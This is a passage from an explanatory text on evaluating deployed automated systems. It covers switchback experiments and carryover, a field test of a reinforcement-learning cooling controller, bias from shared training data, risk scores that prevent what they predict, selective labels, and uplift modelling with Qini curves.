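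Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao (2020), in *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments*, developed the standard theory. They assume that a period's outcome depends on its own treatment and on those of the previous m periods, but on nothing earlier or later. Their estimator uses only the periods that end an unbroken run of m + 1 periods with the system on, or of m + 1 with it off:

estimate = 1/(T − m) × [sum of Y/P over periods that end an "on" run − sum of Y/P over periods that end an "off" run],

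where T is the number of periods, Y is a period's outcome and P is the probability that the lottery would produce such a run.

In an experiment with four one-hour periods and a one-hour carryover (m = 1), suppose the coin tosses give on, on, off, off, and the waits are 16, 12, 16 and 20 minutes. The estimator uses only the second and fourth hours, because the queue was still adjusting in the other two. Two "on" hours in a row had a probability of ¼, as did two "off" hours, so the estimate is (4 × 12 − 4 × 20)/3, or −10.7 minutes. The average across all 16 possible sequences of tosses is −8, so the method is unbiased, though individual estimates vary quite a bit. The plain difference between the two usable hours is also −8 here. In larger experiments, the plain difference usually varies less but has a small bias.

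Bojinov and colleagues also work out how often to toss the coin. Tossing more often gives more independent evidence but fewer unbroken runs. They find that the best design for the worst case uses a fair coin, tossed about once per carryover period, with a double-length block at each end. If the effect of a price change on a ride-hailing market lasts two hours, the company should toss the coin every two hours. By this rule the invented company would toss it every hour and use only the hours that follow an hour of the same kind. Four-hour blocks are easier on the staff, and they are safer if the queue takes two hours to settle.

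Underestimating how long carryover lasts is worse than overestimating it. In one of Bojinov and colleagues' simulations, the true effect was 3 and carryover lasted two periods. The estimates averaged 2 when carryover was assumed to last one period. They averaged the correct 3 when it was assumed to last three periods, with about 50% more variance.

### Effects that change direction

The queue in the example moves steadily towards its new level, but outcomes in real markets can change direction. When a ride-hailing company raises its prices at busy times, bookings fall at first. The higher prices then attract drivers, waits get shorter, and bookings may recover or even exceed their old level. If they do exceed it, a short block would show a drop in bookings even though permanent use would increase them.

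Xiong and colleagues estimated how effects changed over time in a large set of past experiments on a ride-hailing platform. In 68% of cases, the estimated effect changed sign as the treatment went on. Some reversals may be noise, since effects on the platform were small compared with the ordinary variation. Even so, the results are a strong argument against very short blocks. The best design they found used blocks twice as long as the platform's usual ones, on average, and cut the mean squared error by 33%.

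It also chose the switching times at random, which helps separate the effects of its experiment from those of other teams' experiments. If two teams at the invented company both made their changes at noon, a change to the refund rules could look like an effect of the agent.

*Conservative Inference in Switchback Experiments* (2026) shows that, for systems that do settle steadily, the simple difference between on and off periods underestimates the effect of permanent use, because it includes time when the system is still adjusting. The usual formulas also overstate the uncertainty for these systems. An operator who finds a clear benefit this way can therefore be fairly confident of it, but a null result is weak evidence that the system does nothing.

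That reassurance does not hold when effects can reverse. In Pankratev's simulations of severe carryover, the simple comparison gave a statistically significant result in the wrong direction 11% of the time. The most precise of the four methods did so 38% of the time, because its narrow intervals excluded zero more often. An operator should therefore deal with carryover before trying to make the estimate more precise.

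### Testing how long carryover lasts

Most operators guess the length of carryover, but they can check the guess against the data. *Carryover detection in switchback experimentation* (2025) compares estimates that assume different lengths. If the invented company finds a saving of 7.9 minutes after discarding one hour of data and 8.0 after discarding two, one hour was probably enough. If the saving jumps from 5 minutes to 8, the queue was still adjusting in the second hour. The paper's test checks whether the gap is larger than chance would produce.

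Liu and Zhong test a series of carryover lengths, starting with the shortest, and stop at the first one consistent with the data. This gives a lower limit on how long carryover lasts but not an upper limit, because a small experiment may miss carryover that is there. They also test for anticipation, in which people respond to a change before it happens. The invented company's staff might leave a difficult ticket for 20 minutes if they knew the agent was about to be switched on, so the company shouldn't tell them the schedule.

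To test for an overall effect, Liu and Zhong calculate how often a different random assignment would have produced a difference as large as the one observed. They group neighbouring blocks into sections, keep the sections in which every block had the same treatment, and drop the start of each. Then they reassign treatments to those sections in every possible way and recalculate the difference each time. The method works even with few blocks and erratic data, but it can't make up for evidence the design didn't collect.

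Suppose a fare's effects in their ride-hailing example lasted for 1,500 requests, longer than a block of 1,000. The test would need sections of two blocks, and only about five of the ten sections would have the same fare throughout. There are 32 ways to assign two fares to five sections, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or about 6%. The company could not get a result significant at 5% from its 20,000 requests, however large the effect.

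The best block length also depends on autocorrelation, the tendency of neighbouring periods to be busy or quiet together. Wen, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments*, explain this for designs that alternate in a fixed order within each day. Let e₁ and e₂ be the chance variation in two neighbouring periods. If both periods get the same treatment, the error in the comparison depends on the variance of e₁ + e₂. If the treatment changes between them, it depends on the variance of e₁ − e₂. Switching reduces the error because a busy spell that covers both periods adds to both sides of the comparison and cancels out. With a variance of 16 in each period and a correlation of 0.5, switching cuts the variance from 48 to 16.

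Frequent switching is therefore best when neighbouring periods are alike and carryover is weak. Wen and colleagues found mostly positive correlations between periods in two data sets from a ride-hailing company. They recommend switching less often, perhaps once a day, when carryover is strong or when busy periods tend to follow quiet ones. Assigning each period by an independent coin toss makes these correlations matter much less, because neighbouring periods are then as likely to get the same treatment as different ones, but it also loses the gain from deliberate switching.

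A company with separate queues in several countries can also switch them at different times, so that a worldwide busy day affects both sides of the comparison. *Sequentially-Rerandomized Switchback Experiments* (2026) uses the results so far to choose balanced assignments for the next period. To deal with carryover, it compares units that stayed on with units that stayed off.

### Two controllers for one cooling plant

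An early field test of an autonomous AI controller used a similar design. All the tenants of a large building share its cooling plant, so one controller can't cool half of them while another cools the rest. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind, Google and the equipment company Trane tested a controller called BCOOLER on two such plants. One served several buildings on a university campus, and the other served a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

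BCOOLER learned from each plant's data which settings used the least energy, and retrained every day. It could change 12 settings, such as water temperatures and which machines ran, within limits that the building managers set. The comparison was Trane's ordinary controller, which followed fixed rules written by engineers.

The two controllers alternated daily for three months at each site. Because a week has an odd number of days, each controller ran on each day of the week once every two weeks. The researchers dropped the first two hours after each handover to limit carryover. They grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and cooling demand, and compared the controllers only within the same group. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy than the ordinary controller on the campus and 13% less in the mixed-use building, and kept to the comfort limits about as well.

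These savings are impressive, partly because engineers had tuned the ordinary controller while preparing the sites. The savings over a typical plant might therefore be larger. The test also measured the goal directly, since the controller was meant to save energy and the meters recorded energy use.

The design had weaknesses too. The controllers alternated in a fixed order rather than by lottery, so the results can't be tested by re-running the lottery. Two hours may also be too short for a large building, because its walls and floors hold heat longer. If one controller left the building slightly warm at the end of its day, the other would have to remove that heat the next morning, and the first would wrongly appear to have saved energy.

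The tests ran between seasons, and the savings were smaller in hot weather and under heavy load, when the machines were near full capacity and there were fewer ways to run them. BCOOLER's lead grew during the test, and Luo and colleagues suggest that learning, software fixes or cooler weather could explain this. The overall figures therefore average over a period when the controller was still changing. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) rightly treats the work as two field experiments and not as evidence from a wide rollout.

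### Goals that a switchback cannot measure

Energy use suits a switchback because the meter shows a change within minutes and the building starts the next day in nearly the same state. Trust carries over from one block to the next, so a customer who gets a wrong answer from the agent will still distrust the company when the staff take over. If that customer has dealt with both and leaves in the spring, nobody can tell which block caused the loss.

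Retention, reputation and habits all raise this problem, and longer blocks don't solve it unless they last for months. Switchbacks fit Airbnb badly for the same reason. Its guests often return to the site over days or weeks before they book, so one booking can span many blocks.

The invented company's goal falls in between. The company can follow each ticket for 30 days and credit the result to the block in which the customer first wrote. But over half of the tickets staff handle take more than an hour to close, and some will stay open into later blocks. A ticket from a block without the agent may then benefit from staff's lighter workload when the agent comes back on, which makes the two arrangements look more alike than they are.

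For this goal, the company would do better to combine methods. A customer-level holdout can show whether the agent's answers solve problems as well as the staff's, and a switchback can show how much the agent shortens the queue. Running the two at different times keeps them from interfering with each other. To measure effects on trust and retention, the company would need to assign whole countries with their own support desks to the agent or to staff, and keep those assignments for a year, if it had enough countries.

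A two-week switchback also holds the number of staff fixed. The 12-minute wait is what customers would get if the company introduced the agent and kept all its staff. If it cut staff until the wait returned to 20 minutes, the agent would save wages but no waiting time.

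## When the system learns from the data it produces

BCOOLER, the cooling controller, retrained every day on data from the plant it was running. Many deployed systems also learn from their own results, which makes them harder to test. Two versions in the same experiment can learn from each other's data. A risk score can prompt people to prevent the outcomes it predicts, so retraining teaches the next version the wrong risks. A filter that blocks suspicious cases produces no data on how many of them were harmless.

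### Two versions that share their training data

Suppose the invented company's agent records which advice has worked, and a new dishwasher has a common fault. Resetting the machine fixes 60% of cases and cleaning the filter fixes 80%, but nobody knows this yet. By bad luck, cleaning the filter failed for the first few customers. Version A of the agent always gives the advice with the best record so far. Version B does the same for 90% of customers and picks advice at random for the other 10%.

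On its own, A would keep recommending a reset and would solve 60% of cases. B would learn that cleaning the filter works better, recommend it to 95% of customers and solve 79%. But if the company tests them side by side with a shared record, A also learns from B's random choices and solves 80%. B still solves 79%, because only its customers sometimes get the worse advice. A therefore scores one point higher in the test, although B is 19 points better when each runs alone. If the company launches A, the same problem will recur with its next new product, without B there to correct it.

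Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call this kind of error symbiosis bias. Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, prove that it can reverse a test's result for several standard learning algorithms. The test tends to pick the worse algorithm if that algorithm is worse because it experiments too little, but still tends to pick the better one if the problem is too much experimenting. They also suggest a check that fits the gradual launches many companies already use. If overall results get worse as more users move to the apparent winner, the test probably picked the wrong algorithm.

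Brennan and colleagues found some evidence of symbiosis bias in a large, real recommender system. They studied a test that promoted recently published content in randomly chosen countries. People in the other countries also started to watch more recent content, especially where their tastes overlapped with those of the chosen countries. The algorithm in these other countries had not changed, but it was training on data from all the countries. The evidence is only suggestive, because the overlap between countries was not random.

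### What it costs to keep the data apart

An operator can train each version only on its own users' data, or stop all training during the test. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (Si, 2023) instead proposes training both versions on all the data but weighting the records differently.

Suppose a video site tests a new ranking on half its users. Long videos make up 70% of what the new ranking recommends and 50% of what the old one does, so they make up 60% of the combined data. About 58.3% of the long-video records come from the new ranking. To train the new version, the site gives each long-video record a weight of 0.583/0.5, or about 1.17, and each short-video record a weight of 0.75. Long videos then make up 70% of the weighted data, as they would if everyone had the new ranking. In practice, the site has to estimate these shares with a separate model.

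Si compared the methods in 100 simulated tests of such a site, each with 1.28 million users. The table shows how well each method estimated the effect on the proportion of short videos that users saw. The last column comes from separate simulations in which the two versions were identical.

| Training during the test | Average error | Spread between tests | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the combined data | +1.8 points | 0.2 points | 4% |
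| None | +1.1 points | 0.1 points | 6% |
| On separate data | −0.3 points | 1.5 points | 94% |
| On reweighted data | +0.2 points | 0.4 points | 45% |

Separate training removes most of the bias, but tests that use it nearly always show a difference between identical versions. Two models trained on different users end up slightly different by chance, and everyone in a group gets the same model. The usual standard error ignores this, a similar mistake to treating the company's 20,000 waits in 84 blocks as independent. An operator could train several copies of each version and check whether the versions differ by more than copies of the same version do. Reweighting has the same problem to a lesser degree. It did better on the site's other measures, with a false positive rate of about 10%.

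Separate training also works badly when the groups are unequal. When only 20% of Si's simulated users got the new version, the average error was −1.9 points, about as large as with combined data. A model with less data usually performs worse, so the smaller group's version is at a disadvantage. Brennan and colleagues describe a remedy in which an equally small group gets the old version, trained only on that group's data, and everyone else is left out of the comparison. Both versions may still perform worse than they would at full scale.

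The invented company can have a similar problem if its agent learns from tickets that staff have solved. The agent's result of −1 point then depends partly on the holdout, which keeps producing those examples. If the company replaced all its staff, the examples would stop, and the agent might get worse as new products arrived.

### A score that prevents what it predicts

Suppose a hospital uses a score to predict which patients will have a serious fall, and gives extra nursing care to anyone with a predicted risk above 20%. Among frail patients, 40% fall without the extra care and 10% fall with it. The hospital retrains the score each year on the previous year's records.

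| Invented figures | Predicted risk for frail patients | Extra care | Falls per 1,000 frail patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 40% | Yes | 100 |
| Year 2 | 10% | No | 400 |
| Year 3 | 40% | Yes | 100 |

The score is right in the first year, and the extra care prevents 300 falls. But the records now show that only 10% of frail patients fall, so the retrained score rates them as safe and they lose the care that was protecting them.

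If the amount of care rises gradually with the score, the predictions may settle at the wrong level. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with full treatment. The score could settle at 30%, which prompts just enough treatment to lower the risk to 30%. The prediction is then correct, but the patient gets less treatment than the original risk of 50% would justify.

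The hospital could try to correct for the extra care, but its records may not show who got it or whether the score was the reason. It also can't just retrain on patients who had a score and no extra care, because most of them had low-risk scores or seemed safe to the staff.

### Keeping some patients away from the score

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose that hospitals randomly choose some patients to receive no risk score. Doctors treat these patients according to ordinary good practice, and the hospital trains the next version of the score on these patients' outcomes. That version estimates the risk under ordinary care, which doctors need to know when they decide whether to do more.

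A larger holdout makes the next score more accurate but leaves more patients without one. The total cost is

total cost = k₁n + k₂(n) × (N − n),

where N is the number of patients, n is the number held out, k₁ is the average cost for a patient without a score, and k₂(n) is the average cost for a patient whose score was trained on n others. Cost can mean deaths or cases of a disease, for example. As n grows, k₂(n) falls, but more and more slowly. The best holdout is the one where the harm from holding out one more patient equals the benefit to all the patients who get the score.

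The paper also proves that, under some simplifying assumptions, the cost can grow more slowly than the population. Here cost means the harm beyond what would occur with a perfect score. Suppose a health service has N patients a year, updates its score u times a year, and holds out n patients for each update. Three sources of harm matter:

- The held-out patients go without a score, which adds a cost proportional to u × n.
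- The score has errors because it was trained on only n patients. The resulting cost per patient falls in proportion to 1/n, so the total is proportional to N/n.
- The true risks drift between updates, which adds a cost of at most about N/u.

If n and u both grow as N^(1/3), all three costs grow as N^(2/3). A service with eight times the population would hold out twice as many patients per update and update twice as often, and its total cost would be four times as large. If it never updated the score, or retrained it on all patients, the cost would grow at least eightfold. The slower growth depends on more frequent updates, because on a fixed schedule the cost of drift grows in proportion to the population. It also depends on the model continuing to improve with more data.

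Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues apply the idea to pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition involving high blood pressure. Aspirin lowers the risk but has slight risks itself, so doctors use a score to decide who should take it. For a region with 80,000 pregnancies a year and an update every five years, they estimate that the best holdout is 10,271 of the 400,000 women, or about 2.6%. A second method gives a holdout of 13,313, but the expected number of cases is almost the same (8,164, compared with 8,172 for the first method). The exact size therefore matters little, and a holdout that is somewhat too large is safer than one that is too small. They did not have the original patient data, so they used synthetic data to estimate how the score improves with more patients.

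### Whether it is fair to the patients held out

One objection is that the women in the holdout get worse care for the sake of others. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that without a holdout the score becomes inaccurate for everybody, so it can be unethical not to have one. Their figures imply roughly 15 to 30 extra cases of pre-eclampsia in the holdout over five years, and 600 to 1,200 fewer cases among the other women than if nobody had a score. They accept that some hospitals will find it unacceptable to withhold the score from even one patient, and say those hospitals will have to use a less accurate score. They consider a holdout easier to justify for less serious conditions, such as tooth decay.

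This is a good argument about totals, though the figures make it look somewhat stronger than it is, since an outdated score would also prevent some of those cases. It gives no reason why a particular woman should accept a higher risk. A hospital would have a stronger case if it asked for consent and drew a new holdout for each update.

Trials that hospitals are already running can provide some of the same information. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, point out that pausing an established treatment programme would leave its staff without work, whereas a randomised trial can keep them just as busy. Their method combines the trial's control group with the treated patients, reweighted to resemble untreated ones, and it identified the better of two prediction models more reliably than using the control group alone. *Designing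 a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction models* (2025) proposes a non-randomised design for models that keep learning. It compares patients just above the treatment threshold with patients just below it, so it provides little information about patients far from the threshold.

A hospital may first want to know whether its score changes outcomes at all. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) tests this by assigning predictions at random and comparing the results. The formula for the minimum detectable effect gives about 33 patients per group if the outcome rates after the two predictions are 40% and 10%, but about 14,700 if they are 11% and 10%. The paper's own formula gives numbers about half as large, and groups that size would detect the effect only about half the time. Random predictions would also give doctors false scores. Withholding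 the real score for some patients would be safer and would answer nearly the same question.

### Accurate predictions that do harm

Hospitals often judge a prediction model by whether its predictions come true. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows that a harmful model can pass this test. In its example, a cancer centre wants to give fewer dying patients radiotherapy because of the side effects. It uses a model that predicts survival from tumour growth rate, and treats only the patients expected to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they don't get radiotherapy, even though their tumours respond better to it. They then die early, as the model predicted, so the model still appears accurate.

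| Invented figures | Alive after six months, everyone treated | Alive after six months, model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumour | 70% | 70% (treated) |
| Fast-growing tumour | 40% | 20% (untreated) |

Because of the model, 20 in every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours have lost at least some months of life. The model also looks more accurate than before. If the two tumour groups are the same size, its AUC rises from 0.65 to 0.75. The AUC is a common measure of accuracy. It is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen survivor a better prediction than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half.

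The reverse can happen too. The fall score looked inaccurate in its first year because the care it prompted was preventing falls, and a hospital that monitored only accuracy might have withdrawn it.

van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove a surprising result about calibration. A score is calibrated if, for example, 40% of the patients it gives a 40% risk go on to have the outcome. If a score is calibrated both before and after doctors start to use it, then outcomes have not changed at any level of predicted risk. In their setting, this means that the score changed nobody's treatment, or changed it only where treatment makes no difference. The proofs cover a simple case in which doctors previously treated everyone or no one, but the warning applies more widely. The paper criticises American and European regulators for concentrating on predictive performance when they discuss monitoring. It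 recommends giving the score to randomly chosen clinicians and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other clinicians.

### Cases the system blocks

Suppose the invented company adds a fraud filter that refuses the most suspicious 5% of refund requests. The company discovers fraud when a returned parcel turns out to be empty. Customers who are refused never send a parcel, so the company can't tell which of them were honest.

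Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from medical testing, child welfare, policing and content moderation, and *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) describes it in recruitment, where a firm never learns how well the applicants it rejected would have interviewed. Retraining can make the problem worse. In an example from *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), a model accepts only people who turn out well, so its training data contains no evidence against it, and retraining pushes it to the most extreme setting allowed. Unfairness can also go unnoticed, because a system can make two groups look equal among the people it accepts while a gap remains in the whole population (*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, 2026).

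The most direct remedy is to let a few blocked cases through at random. If the filter refuses 5,000 requests a year, the company could pay a random 100 of them. Suppose 30 turn out to be fraudulent. The company can then estimate that about 70% of the people it refuses are honest, or roughly 3,500 customers a year, with a 95% interval from 61% to 79%. At $80 a refund, the 30 frauds cost $2,400. Narrowing the interval to three points either way would require paying about 900 of the refused requests, and the frauds among them would cost about $21,600.

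The company can spend less by releasing borderline cases more often than highly suspicious ones, as long as every kind of case has some chance of release. It must also record those chances so that it can weight the results correctly.

Insurers have the same problem in reverse, because they investigate suspicious claims and pay the rest without checking. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) argues that an insurer that always investigates the highest-scoring claims may never learn what fraud looks like. It suggests choosing claims at random, with each claim's probability of selection proportional to its predicted chance of fraud. In the paper's simulations, this rule learned the true pattern, while the usual one could fail to. The insurer catches less of the fraud it already recognises but may find other kinds.

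Lenders rarely approve loans at random, because bad loans are expensive. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) used data from a lender that did. It found that testing a model only on accepted borrowers gives misleading results, since an earlier model had scored those borrowers as the safest. Guessing how rejected applicants would have repaid improved the model only modestly. Including a range of such guesses when estimating how well the model works was more useful. Using those estimates to decide how many applicants to accept raised profit by about 8%.

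Random release is unacceptable when a single mistake could seriously hurt someone. The invented company can risk an $80 refund, but it should not send customers a random sample of the repair advice that its safety filter blocked. Engineers can instead judge whether that advice is dangerous without anyone following it. Lending is a harder case, since a borrower who can't repay is also harmed.

An operator can sometimes learn about blocked cases without releasing any. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) describes a cryptocurrency trading system that can follow the market after it rejects a trade, although making the trade might have moved the price. When several people make the decisions, researchers can also compare strict reviewers with lenient ones, who let through some cases that the strict reviewers would block.

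### Mistakes that pass the check

Many operators now use one language model to check another's work, and people review only the outputs the checker flags. The operator learns about the checker's false alarms but not the errors it missed. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, discuss this problem for AI systems that write medical notes. They cite a study of a system that advises on children's care, in which AI judges passed 89–100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe. They recommend that clinicians also review a random sample of unflagged cases without knowing the judge's verdict, which requires only the clinicians' time.

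If the operator also uses the judge's scores to choose prompts or train the model, those scores become another proxy that the team optimizes. For example, if the judge doesn't check whether a note tells a patient with chest pain when to seek emergency help, later notes may omit that advice more often. In one study that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, a new prompt reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 points according to the study's judge, but by only 13.1 points according to a judge from another model family. The prompt also reduced correct diagnoses by between 2 and 58 points, depending on the model.

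Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore recommend comparing each changed system with the one it would replace, on cases that were not used to develop the changed system. The assessors should not know which system produced which answer. Once a team uses the results to make further changes, those cases are no longer an independent test.

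## Finding whom the system helps: uplift modelling

At the invented company, tickets handled by the agent are solved slightly less often than those handled by staff (70% against 71%), but the difference varies widely between kinds of ticket.

| Kind of ticket (invented figures) | Share of tickets | Solved with agent | Solved by staff | Effect of agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing questions | 30% | 95% | 90% | +5 points |
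| Disputes | 50% | 53% | 68% | −15 points |
| Out-of-hours requests | 20% | 75% | 50% | +25 points |

If the company sends disputes to staff and everything else to the unchanged agent, 77.5% of problems should stay solved, 6.5 percentage points more than with staff alone.

Uplift is the treatment effect for a particular kind of person or task:

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x].

Here X is what the company knows about a ticket before it decides who will handle it, and τ(x) is the average effect among tickets with X = x. A random holdout makes uplift measurable because it puts tickets of every kind in both groups. X must not include anything that happens after the decision. If the company labels a ticket a dispute only after the customer starts arguing with the agent, the agent's mistakes create disputes, and the comparison with staff is no longer fair.

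Uplift is still an average. An effect of −15 points could mean that, of every 100 customers, the agent fails 15 whom staff would have helped and helps none whom staff would have failed, or that it fails 35 and helps 20. In the second case, the company would need to find something in X that separates the 20 from the 35 before it could do better than sending all disputes to staff.

### Ranking by outcome or by effect

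Suppose the agent can take only a fifth of the tickets. A manager who ranks tickets by the agent's success rate will give it billing questions, of which it solves 95%. Staff would have solved 90% of those anyway, so the share of all tickets solved rises by 20% × 5, or one percentage point. A manager who ranks by uplift will give the agent out-of-hours requests. It solves only 75% of these, but staff would have solved 50%, so the share of all tickets solved rises by 20% × 25, or five points.

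Marketers divide customers into four types by how they respond to an offer. "Persuadables" stay only if they get the offer, "sure things" stay either way, "lost causes" leave either way, and "sleeping dogs" leave because they get it. *Machine Learning Prescriptive Canvas for Optimizing Business Outcomes* (2022) points out that a retention team judged by how many of its targeted customers stay has a reason to target sure things. Judging the agent by its success rate creates the same incentive.

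The opposite rule is to rank by risk, which here means giving the agent the tickets that staff are least likely to solve. If the agent can take a fifth of the tickets, this rule picks out-of-hours requests and does as well as ranking by uplift. But disputes come next, so if the agent could take two fifths, ranking by risk would gain two points, compared with six for ranking by uplift.

### How to estimate uplift

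With three kinds of ticket and 10,000 customers in each group, the company can simply compare the agent with the staff within each kind. The standard errors are 0.7 points for billing, 1.0 for disputes and 1.5 for out-of-hours requests, all much smaller than the effects. Once the company also considers the product, the customer's history and the wording of the message, most combinations contain only a few customers, so it needs a model that uses data from similar tickets to estimate the effect for each combination.

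The two-model method trains one model on customers with the agent and another on the holdout, then estimates the agent's effect on each new ticket as the difference between their predictions. Each model is trained to predict outcomes well, which doesn't guarantee a good estimate of the difference. *Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning* (Künzel, Sekhon and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which a treatment has the same effect on everybody, but only ten people receive it. An analyst sensibly fits a straight line to those ten and a more detailed, stepped curve to the many untreated people. Subtracting one from the other makes the steps look like differences in the effect.

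The transformed-outcome method gives each customer a score whose average equals the uplift:

score = TY/π − (1 − T)Y/(1 − π),

where T is 1 for customers with the agent and 0 for the holdout, and π is the chance of getting the agent. With an even lottery, a problem solved by the agent scores +2, one solved by staff scores −2, and an unsolved one scores 0. For disputes, the average is ½ × 0.53 × 2 − ½ × 0.68 × 2 = −0.15, as it should be. Any ordinary prediction model can then learn the score from X. However, scores of +2 and −2 are very noisy measures of an effect of −0.15. For the 10,000 disputes in the test, the average score has a standard error of 1.5 points, against 1.0 for a plain comparison. With a 5% holdout, each problem solved by staff would score −20.

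Künzel and colleagues proposed the X-learner, which has three steps:

1. Train the same two models as in the two-model method.
2. Estimate an effect for every customer by combining the actual outcome with the predicted one. If the agent solved a dispute that staff would have had a 68% chance of solving, the estimated effect is 1 − 0.68 = +0.32. If the agent failed, it is 0 − 0.68 = −0.68. For held-out customers, subtract the actual outcome from the prediction for the agent.
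3. Train one model on the estimated effects in each group, and take a weighted average of the two.

With the usual weights, the X-learner relies mostly on the effects estimated with the better first model. If the holdout is only 5% of customers, the company can predict the agent's results accurately but not the staff's. The X-learner then gives 95% of the weight to the effects it estimated for held-out customers, because those estimates use the predictions of the agent's results.

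The R-learner starts by predicting each customer's outcome from X without regard to who handled the ticket. Call this prediction m(X), and let e(X) be the chance of getting the agent. The method then looks for the function τ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

sum over customers of [(Y − m(X)) − (T − e(X)) × τ(X)]².

The first bracket is how much better or worse the customer did than expected, and the method estimates how much of that difference depends on who handled the ticket. For disputes, m is 0.605, so a dispute that the agent solved gives an estimated effect of 0.395/0.5 = +0.79, and one it failed to solve gives −0.605/0.5 = −1.21. These values vary much less than +2 and −2, and the standard error for disputes falls back to about 1.0 points.

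A causal forest is a method for finding groups of people whom a treatment affects differently. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) used one with 3,000 trees, each grown on a random sample of the data. Each tree splits people by one characteristic at a time, choosing the splits that make the estimated effects in the resulting groups differ most, and stops when the groups get too small. To estimate the effect for a new person, the forest weights each person in the data by how often they land in the same group as the new person. It then subtracts the weighted average outcome without treatment from the weighted average with it. The forest doesn't use a person's outcome to set that person's weight, which prevents a chance result from creating its own group.

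| Method | Does well when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Two models | Both groups are large and follow different patterns | Errors in either model look like uplift |
| Transformed outcome | The lottery is even and the sample is huge | Very noisy |
| X-learner | One group is much larger, or the effect is simpler than the outcome | Depends on the first two models |
| R-learner | Many things affect the outcome but few affect the uplift | Needs good predictions of outcomes and, without a lottery, of who gets the system |
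| Causal forest | The sample is large and effects vary a lot | Pulls unusual effects towards the average |

In Künzel and colleagues' simulations, no method was best in every simulation, and the transformed-outcome method did poorly. An operator should therefore try several methods and compare the rankings they produce.

### Checking a ranking when nobody's true effect is known

A company never sees the same customer's outcome both with and without the agent, so it can check predicted effects only for groups. It takes customers it did not use to train the model, ranks them by predicted uplift, and compares the outcomes of top-ranked customers who got the agent with those of top-ranked customers in the holdout.

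A Qini curve repeats this for larger and larger shares of the ranking. *Improving uplift model evaluation on RCT data* (2022) gives the standard formula for the gain among the top-ranked share s:

gain = successes with the system − (number served/number held out) × successes in the holdout.

In the invented test, the top fifth by uplift contains 2,000 customers with the agent and 2,000 in the holdout. Of these, 1,500 customers with the agent had their problems solved, compared with 1,000 in the holdout. The gain is 500 solved problems, or five percentage points across the 10,000 customers in the agent group. Here are four rankings on the same data.

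| Share of tickets the agent takes | By uplift | By agent's success rate | By risk | At random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +5.0 | +1.0 | +5.0 | −0.2 |
| 50% | +6.5 | +6.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 70% | +3.5 | +3.5 | −2.5 | −0.7 |
| 100% | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

All four curves end at −1, the average effect, because at that point everyone gets the agent. *Who Benefits from Telemonitoring?* (2026), a study of home blood-pressure monitoring, explains that a rising stretch contains people the treatment helps, a flat stretch contains people it makes no difference to, and a falling stretch suggests harm. The company should stop extending the agent to more people at 50%, where the curve peaks.

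The Qini coefficient summarises each curve as one number, the area between the curve and the random line. It is 4.1 for ranking by uplift, 2.9 for ranking by success rate and 1.1 for ranking by risk. Definitions vary (*About evaluation metrics for contextual uplift modeling*, 2021), and some don't subtract the random line, so coefficients from different papers may not be comparable.

Yadlowsky, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects*, treat the Qini coefficient as one of a family of measures. Each is a weighted average, over all values of u, of the difference between the average effect among the top-ranked share u and the average effect on everyone. For the invented company, this difference is 25 − (−1) = 26 points at u = 20% and 14 points at u = 50%. The Qini coefficient gives more weight to large shares. Weighting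 all shares equally puts more emphasis on the very top of the ranking, which suits a treatment that helps only a few people a great deal.

If a ranking is unrelated to the effect, any such average is zero, so its confidence interval can be used to test whether the ranking is better than chance. Yadlowsky and colleagues found no significant evidence that the effect varied between people in two large trials of blood-pressure treatment, but strong evidence that it did in a large advertising trial.

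The best check is a new experiment on the rule. The company could use the rule to route half of its new customers and send the other half to staff. Old data can only show how the rule would have done under the old conditions. For instance, staff might get worse at disputes when they handle nothing else, and only a new trial would reveal that.

### Keeping customers: the highest risk or the largest effect

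Companies that want to keep customers usually predict which ones are most likely to leave and send them an offer. In *Retention Futility*, Ascarza (2018) used two field experiments to test whether these are the right customers to target. A North American membership organisation added a gift to some of its renewal letters, and a Middle Eastern mobile phone company texted some customers an offer of extra credit. Ascarza used random forests to estimate how much each offer changed different customers' chances of leaving.

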